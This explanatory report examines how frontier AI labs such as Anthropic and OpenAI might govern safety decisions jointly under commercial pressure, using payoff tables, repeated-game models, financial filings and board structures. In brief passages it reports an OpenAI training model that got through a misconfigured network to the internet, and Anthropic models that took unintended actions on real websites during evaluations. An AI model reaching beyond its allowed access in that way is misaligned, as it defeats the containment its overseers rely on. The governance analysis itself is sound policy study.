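# Shared governance of frontier AI development under commercial pressure

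## What does it mean to govern frontier AI development jointly?

Frontier labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Each lab mostly decides alone how fast to build a stronger model, when to sell it and how much to spend on making it safe. Under shared governance, at least one other party has a formal say in such a decision. That party might be the lab's staff, its shareholders, a rival or a government, and its say can range from a right to comment to a veto.

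Safety spending here includes the money, staff and computing power a lab devotes to making its models safer, and the delay it accepts to do so. Delay became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that the heads of several rival firms soon agreed. But acting on that agreement is hard for whichever firm must slow down first, and harder still if its income is falling.

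### Who gains and who risks what from a release

A lab that develops frontier AI gains customers but risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and some of that risk comes from its competitors. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that new models drive demand and therefore revenue, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful.

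Employees gain through their pay and, if they own shares, through the company's value. They also see a model's faults before outsiders do, and what they ship affects their careers and consciences.

Investors supply the money and want growth. Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its last private funding round, and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Shareholders also have some reason to value caution, because they lose money if misbehaving models stop the company from making sales.

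Cloud partners rent computing power to AI labs. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and a successful release helps it pay. But the big cloud companies also sell their own models, and Anthropic warned that they might favour those in pricing or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A cloud partner given a say over a lab's pace may therefore also be the lab's competitor.

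Deployers, the firms that build a lab's model into their own products or operations, can suffer when the model misbehaves and also when its safeguards interfere with their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI warned users the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, while Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Deployers therefore may not always vote for more safety. They do have leverage over labs. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue without long-term contracts, the L.A. Times reported.

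Governments hope for growth, tax revenue and a security advantage. They are also accountable for harm to people who never bought an AI product, and only they can turn a rule into law. The general public bears much of the risk and has no representative other than governments.

### Which decisions they could share

The safety budget is the least visible of these decisions. Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and its returns are unclear, but gave no spending figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It disclosed that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The 6% is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted as safety work, and anyone who shared in setting the budget would have to agree on that definition first. Some safety work also uses resources outside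 any research budget. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The next decision is whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before labs continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The goal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare.

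Labs usually use a trained model internally before outsiders can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. A governance scheme can easily overlook internal use because no customer is involved, yet internal use can give a model access to the company's code and infrastructure. External release is the more familiar decision, and a lab can decide against it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

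The last decision is whether to halt after something goes wrong. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got through a misconfigured network and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and it now has a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A committee of rivals and shareholders can't meet that quickly, so outsiders could realistically share only in agreeing beforehand on the rule that triggers a halt and in the decision to resume.

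### How strong a say

The weakest form of joint governance gives outsiders only information. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who get access to internal material such as unreleased models and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. This kind of access lets assessors find and describe a problem, but not stop a training run.

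Consultation adds a right to comment before the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group uses its expertise to recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the result.

How much power a vote adds depends largely on how many seats come with it. In most European countries that put employees on company boards, employees hold a minority of the seats, so shareholders who vote together can always outvote them. EPI's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* quotes a French employee representative who had not managed to overturn a single vote since 1999.

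A veto lets one party block a decision alone. OpenAI's first safety framework gave its board a veto over decisions to develop and deploy models, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). A narrow veto can give a party more influence than a broad minority vote. EPI found that employee representatives with powers over matters such as working hours had more real influence than colleagues who sat on the board and discussed strategy.

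The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the parties disagree. A veto over release favours caution because the model stays in the lab, but a veto over halting lets the same party keep a dangerous training run going.

### Codetermination, profit-sharing and binding mechanisms

Codetermination is a legal right of employees to take part in running their company, through seats on the board and through works councils, which are elected bodies that deal with daily working conditions. Germany has the best-known version of both. In a supermarket with a strong works council, for example, the manager needs the council's agreement before moving staff to late shifts. The right is not specific to safety, so whether it would slow a risky AI release depends on which decisions the law covers and what the employees want.

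Profit-sharing gives other firms, employees or the public a claim on a firm's profits. Suppose two bakeries on the same street each give the other 30% of their profits. If a customer worth €10 in profit switches bakeries, the winning bakery keeps €7 but loses the €3 it used to receive from its neighbour. Winning the customer is still profitable, but the gain is €4 instead of €10. Rival labs could reach a similar result through cross-holdings, where one firm owns a stake in another, and a lab could promise the public a share of any extremely large profits through a windfall clause. However, bakeries that gain less from winning each other's customers also have less reason to keep prices low.

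A binding mechanism is anything that penalizes breaking a shared decision or makes breaking it impossible. A tenant's deposit is an everyday example, since the tenant loses some of it if the flat comes back damaged. For labs, the equivalent might be a bond, an arbitration clause or a law. Without a binding mechanism, a party can join a decision and then leave when it starts to harm its interests.

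### Two kinds of commercial pressure

One form of commercial pressure is a race for a large prize while money is plentiful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms scientists in every field. Gan set the model up so that racing labs take 18 months, then calculated that they would take 69 months under a common rule serving their joint interest. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Customer revenue plays no part in the labs' payoffs. They rush because of the prize, and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. People seem to behave in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race leaned more towards the unsafe option.

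The other form is a fall in returns, when cash is short and safety looks like a cost to cut. The best evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces to company accounts. When a firm's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. They also studied three outside shocks to cash flow, including the 2007–08 financial crisis, and found that injuries tended to rise when firms lost cash and fall when they gained it. Their explanation is that safety is easy to postpone because it brings benefits slowly and is hard to measure.

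These two pressures can work against each other, as they did in American metal mines. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that a 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker. Higher prices brought in cash that could have paid for safety, but they also made lost production more expensive, and the second effect was larger. They also studied mines whose parent company owned another mine producing a different metal. When the other metal's price rose, the parent had more cash but the first mine's output was worth no more than before, and injuries at the first mine fell.

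So a drop in demand leaves a mine with less money for safety, but it also means that time spent on safety sacrifices less revenue. A lab might experience only the first effect. Much of what it is racing for lies in the future, so it could run out of cash today while the reward for arriving first stays just as large. Anthropic has said that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash, because its revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, NDTV Profit reported. This is a possible risk, and we can't infer from the mining figures how large the effect would be at a lab. An injured miner also costs the mine money, whereas much of the harm from a failed AI system could fall on people outside the lab.

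### Why labs that want to be careful may still cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard account of the problem. It describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperation here means that labs maintain an acceptable level of investment in safe development while still competing in everything else. If one lab cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals' chances of winning drop, so they cut their testing too. The labs end up in roughly the same positions as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems.

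This table uses invented payoffs to illustrate the logic. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Lab A careless | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs prefer 6 each to 2 each. But each lab earns 2 more by being careless, whatever the other does. Each therefore gains by defecting, which means breaking a shared safety rule while the other lab keeps it.

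Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are payoffs in the table: a higher payoff when both labs are careful, a smaller loss for a careful lab whose rival is careless, a smaller gain from defecting, and a worse result when both are careless. The fifth is trust, the probability *p* that a lab assigns to its rival being careful. Suppose customers begin to avoid a lab that is careless while its rival is careful, so that defection earns 5 instead of 8. Being careful is then worth 6*p* on average and being careless 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a lab does better by being careful if *p* is above two-thirds. If insurance also raises the payoff of a careful lab with a careless rival from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to one-half. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a USB connector maker that would gain almost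 nothing by ignoring the standard, because its plug would fit few devices.

The argument depends on the assumption that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. This may not hold for real labs, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Anthropic began as a breakaway from OpenAI and has since overtaken it, according to the L.A. Times, so an early lead doesn't guarantee that a lab will stay ahead. Still, labs that believe speed matters will act on that belief.

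Treating the game as a single round is also too pessimistic, because labs deal with each other repeatedly and can reward care and punish defection. But the 2019 paper notes that if progress is fast enough, the game may come closer to a single round, and this qualification looks more important now than it did then. Carelessness is also hard to detect. A lab can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word.

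The two commercial pressures change different payoffs. In the version where mutual care earns 6, defection earns 5 and a lone careful lab gets 0, a bigger prize for the winner might raise the payoff for defection to 7. Even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful then does better by defecting. A cash shortage lowers the payoff for care instead. If safety work becomes harder to afford and each careful lab's payoff falls by 2, mutual care earns only 4, less than the 5 from defection. Sharing profits could help in the first case by shrinking what the winner takes from the loser. It would do little in the second, where both labs need a way to pay for safety work while money is tight.

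## Have labs' own safety promises and boards held under commercial pressure?

Competing for a large prize and running short of cash put different pressures on a lab, and its accounts help show which it faces. Anthropic's accounts are the most useful because it had to publish detailed figures before selling shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and Alphabet doesn't report Google DeepMind's profits separately.

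### Are returns falling?

Anthropic is growing quickly, but less quickly than it was. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. The increase in dollars also shrank, from roughly $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

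Anthropic's costs rose faster than its revenue. Operating expenses went from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put that purchase at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, which is more than the entire loss. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the company still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%, and each extra dollar of revenue added only about six cents of profit by this measure.

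Price cuts on new models and customer discounts cost about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may be the reason. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to the products, writing that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

Year over year, though, Anthropic's spending on computing fell sharply relative to revenue. Its computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Revenue rose by about 1,200%. These figures imply that Anthropic spent around $1.70 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the 2025 period, and around 57 cents in the 2026 period. One expensive quarter isn't enough to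 establish that returns are declining.

Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion over the same nine months was an accounting effect that involved no cash leaving the company. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat the rising value of those notes as a loss.

Anthropic has enough cash to cover its near-term commitments. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The November share sale then raised $81.3 billion, and six chip and cloud companies put in another $26 billion. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion in total, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it needs to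 keep growing to pay for that.

Investors have quickly changed their minds about Anthropic's value. In October, doubts about the returns on data centres led to a sell-off in AI shares, and some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's shares opened about a third above the offer price.

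No frontier lab appears to publish a reliable figure for safety's share of its staff or budget. The closest is Anthropic's disclosure that safety used 6% of its research computing in one sample week. Financial Express reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Without a count of those who work on safety, outsiders can't check whether safety spending has kept pace with revenue.

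### What became of the promises

A frontier lab has commercially important news almost every week, so a weakened safety promise will nearly always coincide with a product launch or a funding round. That makes timing poor evidence that commercial pressure caused the change. Stronger evidence would be decision-makers giving competition or cost as their reason, or safety staff describing how they lost resources to a product.

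OpenAI made its best-known promise in July 2023. It set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so if its total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

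Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is direct testimony about commercial priorities, although Leike had lost an internal argument. The team may instead have lost influence when Sam Altman returned as chief executive, because its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove him in November 2023. Both causes may have contributed.

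The evidence on shortened testing is weaker. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. Its anonymous sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can shorten tests without making them worse, so the shorter schedule alone doesn't show whether OpenAI took more risk. It would help to know which dangers testers had no time to look for.

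Some promises include exceptions for competition. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote.

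Such conditional promises protect a lab from the worst outcome in the previous section's payoff table, staying careful while its rival is careless. They might also deter the rival, which can no longer count on being the only careless lab. But each lab decides for itself whether its rival has been careless. If one lab drops a safeguard because it wrongly believes its rival has done so, the rival then has a real reason to drop its own.

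When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other labs from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to disclose more than before, through regular risk reports.

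Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest evidence among these cases that commercial rivalry led a lab to loosen a safety promise, because a senior decision-maker gave rivalry as a reason. It isn't evidence about falling returns, because Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month.

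The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale repeated the same condition. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but that the rest of its pacing plan must apply across the industry. On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise, that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But he set no threshold for stopping, and Anthropic will judge for itself when it is confident enough.

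Amodei added that the money from the sale strengthened the company's resolve. The workplace evidence from the previous section only partly supports him. A rich lab with fast-growing sales can afford to delay a release, but it also gives up more revenue by delaying, as a mine does when metal prices are high.

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened safety promises while investors were eager to fund both companies, so competition with other labs seems a likelier reason than a shortage of money. Neither company has yet been through a real slump as a frontier lab.

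### When labs did stop

Both companies have also accepted delays that put them at some disadvantage. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The 11-day halt in September was broader and also covered evaluation.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It published this finding in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), less than three weeks before its prospectus, when bad news could have lowered the price of its shares.

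OpenAI has also put off its share sale, saying it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman acknowledged that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs" but argued that pacing would be worth them. Other companies were postponing their share sales that autumn because of volatile markets, so safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason.

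The pauses are stronger evidence than any policy document, because OpenAI gave up research time and didn't wait for an agreement with its rivals. But the September halt and Anthropic's suspension both came after something had gone wrong, and a lab has selfish reasons to contain a model that can reach the internet, such as avoiding lawsuits and damage to its own systems. Stopping because of a danger that researchers only expect would be harder. The stops were also short and applied to research rather than to models already on sale. They show that labs will give up days or weeks after a scare, but giving up six months while a competitor wins customers would be much harder.

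### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The strength of a company's promises to itself depends on who can enforce them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, to choose most of the board.

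The share sale added further layers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
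| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders as individuals | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that the trustees believe is unsafe. They can't block the release, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can't dismiss Amodei directly either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But they can persuade the directors they elected or, if that fails, replace them. A new board majority could then overrule or dismiss Amodei. This takes time, and customers might already be using the model by then.

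The trust also has to fill its seats. In early October 2026, before the share sale, it had filled only three of its four places on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including Amodei, the chief executive, who had the right to break a tie. If those three had voted together, the trust's directors could not have won a vote against them.

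Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist, the head of a national security think tank and the head of a global health organisation, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good body for governing a company but not like an AI safety body. If he is right, they may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

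The Legal 500 found that the first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust and did not include the founders' 50.1% share, which came later. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to help insulate its founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The share does this well, because Anthropic can sell any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' percentage, so investors unhappy about safety spending can't outvote them. But it equally protects founders who want to move faster than investors or the public would like.

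A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, and if they can't agree, its votes generally divide in proportion to those of the Class A shareholders. The arrangement starts to end when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. After that, public shareholders would elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep its majority. The board would also move to overlapping three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported, which would slow shareholders in replacing even the directors they elect.

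It is harder to establish who can change or abolish the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from May 2024, warned that shareholders might be able to overrule the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate it. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter. Under the charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

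Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This would be an improvement in one way, since outside investors could not remove the trust by themselves, but it would give the final say to people whose wealth depends on the share price. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the trust's caution made the share price fall sharply, the people able to overrule it would be among those losing the most.

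### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed, and can remove, the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's control rests on these special rights rather than its stake, which was only about a quarter of the company after the restructuring.

In the same disagreement about releasing a model, the company's leaders first accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can then demand stronger safeguards or stop the release. If the managers resist, the foundation can replace the company's directors. The committee has more direct power than the Anthropic trust because it can block a release without changing the board first.

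The attorneys general of Delaware and California also act as an outside check on OpenAI's structure. They could have opposed its restructuring, but agreed not to on certain conditions. Among other conditions, Delaware required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Shareholders can't vote to remove that requirement.

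In practice, OpenAI's foundation and company are less separate than their legal structure suggests. When the structure began, the two boards had almost the same members, so the foundation would have been supervising itself. A board's legal power may also be hard to use. OpenAI's earlier board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

The agreement with the attorneys general could also change. One person interviewed by Fortune predicted that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure prevented the company from going public at a reasonable valuation. Such a request would put commercial pressure on the safeguard itself, and would be most likely when OpenAI was short of money. This is only a prediction so far, and postponing the share sale has made the question less urgent.

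### Would independent safety officials hold out better?

Boards depend on what their staff tell them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that this was a serious weakness at OpenAI. Under its rules at the time, the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to supervise, appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. Members rotated every year, and the rules gave them no protection from dismissal. The group also decided which cases to send to the board, so the board might never hear about a danger that the group judged not to be serious.

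Caputo's remedy is to protect a lab's safety staff much as the US protects its central bank, the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president needs a good reason to remove one. The Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money. These protections let it raise interest rates before an election even if the president objects. For safety staff, Caputo proposes limits on dismissal, appointments that the board must approve, and funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

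Of the cases above, these protections would have helped the superalignment team most. If OpenAI had put the promised computing power under the team's own control in 2023, its leaders could not have refused the team's requests one by one. In the dispute over testing, protected officials could have told the board, without fearing for their jobs, that they needed more time. But the company's leaders could still have gone ahead with the release, so the officials would also have needed a right to delay it. At Anthropic, the proposal would probably have changed nothing, because the company rewrote its policy openly and even officials with secure jobs would have had to apply the new rules.

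The comparison with the Federal Reserve also overstates how secure a lab's safety officials would be. Congress established the Fed's independence by law, and a president can't repeal a law alone. A lab's board could protect its safety officials one year and withdraw that protection the next. To prevent this, the lab would have to put the protection in something the board can't easily change, such as the company's charter or an agreement with an attorney general. Caputo accepts that labs would still need outside regulation.

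Caputo also admits that independent officials would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go towards the benefits of AI. They could also wrongly block a useful model. American courts have become less willing to accept independent officials in government since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The ruling doesn't cover private companies, but part of its reasoning also applies to them, namely that someone has to answer for an official who is hard to remove.

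If returns fell, a separate safety fund would probably matter most, and its value would depend on what it held. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has placed 846.8 million of its own non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, in what it calls its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, those shares were worth around $70 billion. A safety fund that held the lab's own shares would lose value as the share price fell, just when managers had the most reason to cut safety spending. Government bonds or prepaid computing time would be much safer.

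## When is an agreement on safety spending stable, and what does a fall in returns do to it?

A safety agreement between rival labs holds without a court to enforce it as long as each lab expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by cheating. If one lab breaks the agreement, the other can respond by cutting its own safety work, and fear of that response may be enough to keep both careful. Economists analyse such arrangements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice year after year. A lab's promise to itself lacks this deterrent, because usually only its own board can object if the lab breaks it.

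### The condition for a stable agreement

Suppose a lab that breaks the agreement makes a one-time gain *G*. Cooperation then ends, and in every later year the lab earns *L* less than it would have by keeping the agreement. The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, is the value today of $1 of profit received a year from now. At δ = 0.9, losing $1 billion next year is as bad as losing $900 million today, and losing it in two years is as bad as losing $810 million today.

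If cooperation never resumes, the losses in today's money are δ*L* + δ²*L* + δ³*L* and so on, which add up to δ*L*/(1 − δ). A lab therefore keeps the agreement if

*G* ≤ δ*L*/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

A company whose investors require a return of 10% a year has a discount factor of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For that company, losing $1 billion every year from next year onwards is as bad as losing $10 billion today.

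Every member has to pass this test separately, so a rich lab's patience can't make up for a rival's need for cash this quarter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives the same requirement for two sellers who keep prices high together. Both must be patient enough, so whether the arrangement lasts depends on the less patient one.

### A worked example with two labs

The numbers here are invented. When two labs are both careful, each earns *m* = $20 billion a year before safety costs and spends *s* = $2 billion on safety, which leaves $18 billion. If only one lab skips the safety work, it saves the $2 billion, releases its models sooner and takes customers from its rival. It earns 1.5*m*, or $30 billion, while the careful lab is left with 0.3*m* − *s*, or $4 billion. If both skip the safety work, accidents and distrust shrink the market and each lab earns 0.7*m*, or $14 billion.

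A lab that defects therefore gains 30 − 18 = 12 this year and loses 18 − 14 = 4 in every later year. The agreement holds if δ is at least 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75. A company that requires a 10% return easily meets this condition, since by defecting it would give up the equivalent of $40 billion today to gain $12 billion.

The table shows what happens when the market shrinks by half. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

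| Situation | Market this year | Market later | Safety bill | Gain from defecting | Yearly loss afterwards | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady market | 20 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| One-year slump | 10 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.636 |
| Permanent slump | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Last good year before a permanent slump | 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.923 |
| Permanent slump, smaller bill | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |

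A one-year slump makes the agreement easier to keep, because a defector has less business to steal that year, while later years are worth as much as before. In a permanent slump, the two labs earn $8 billion each if both are careful and $7 billion each if both are careless, so a defector risks losing only $1 billion a year.

An agreement is most at risk in the last good year before a permanent fall in returns. A lab can still take customers from a full-sized market, and it has little left to lose afterwards. The company in our example with a 10% return would gain $12 billion and lose the equivalent of $10 billion, so it would defect while its accounts still looked excellent. A year later, with the slump under way, the same company would have kept the agreement.

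Knowing that a slump is coming can therefore damage the agreement more than the slump itself. A less patient lab, with δ = 0.8, keeps the agreement when a slump arrives without warning, even if it then learns that the slump will last seven years. But if it knows a year ahead that a slump of only two years is coming, it defects before the slump begins. Its rival can make the same calculation and may defect even earlier.

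Slower growth can weaken an agreement even if returns don't fall, because it reduces what a lab stands to lose by breaking the agreement. The example needs a discount factor of only 0.68 if the market and the safety bill both grow by 10% a year, but 0.83 if both shrink by 10% a year. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 would weaken an agreement of this kind only if the company had taken it as a sign of slower growth in the years ahead.

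The last row of the table shows that the agreement can remain stable if the safety bill shrinks with the market. In a steady market the required discount factor is 0.625 + 1.25*s*/*m*, which depends only on the ratio of the bill to the market. A rule that labs spend a tenth of *m* on safety is therefore equally stable in a large market and a small one, while a rule that they run a fixed list of tests gets harder to keep as the market shrinks. If the bill stays fixed at $2 billion and *m* falls below about $6.7 billion, the agreement is unstable however patient the labs are, because two careful labs then earn less than two careless ones.

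Labs that tie safety spending to revenue might keep their agreement through a slump because it lets them do too little safety work. Halving safety spending generally buys less safety, and a model doesn't become less dangerous when its sales fall.

### Booms, slumps and false alarms

Economists worked out most of this theory for companies that keep prices high without a written contract. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984 working paper, revised 1986) assumes that demand varies randomly and independently between periods, and that firms see current demand before they set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market, so cheating is most profitable when demand is high, while the punishment depends on average demand later. The same happens in the two-lab example, where a one-year boom with *m*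 = 30 raises the required discount factor from 0.75 to 0.81.

In their model, the firms avoid a collapse by lowering prices in booms just enough to make cheating unattractive. Customers benefit from the lower prices. The equivalent for labs might be to relax their safety rules in boom years, when more people are using their models.

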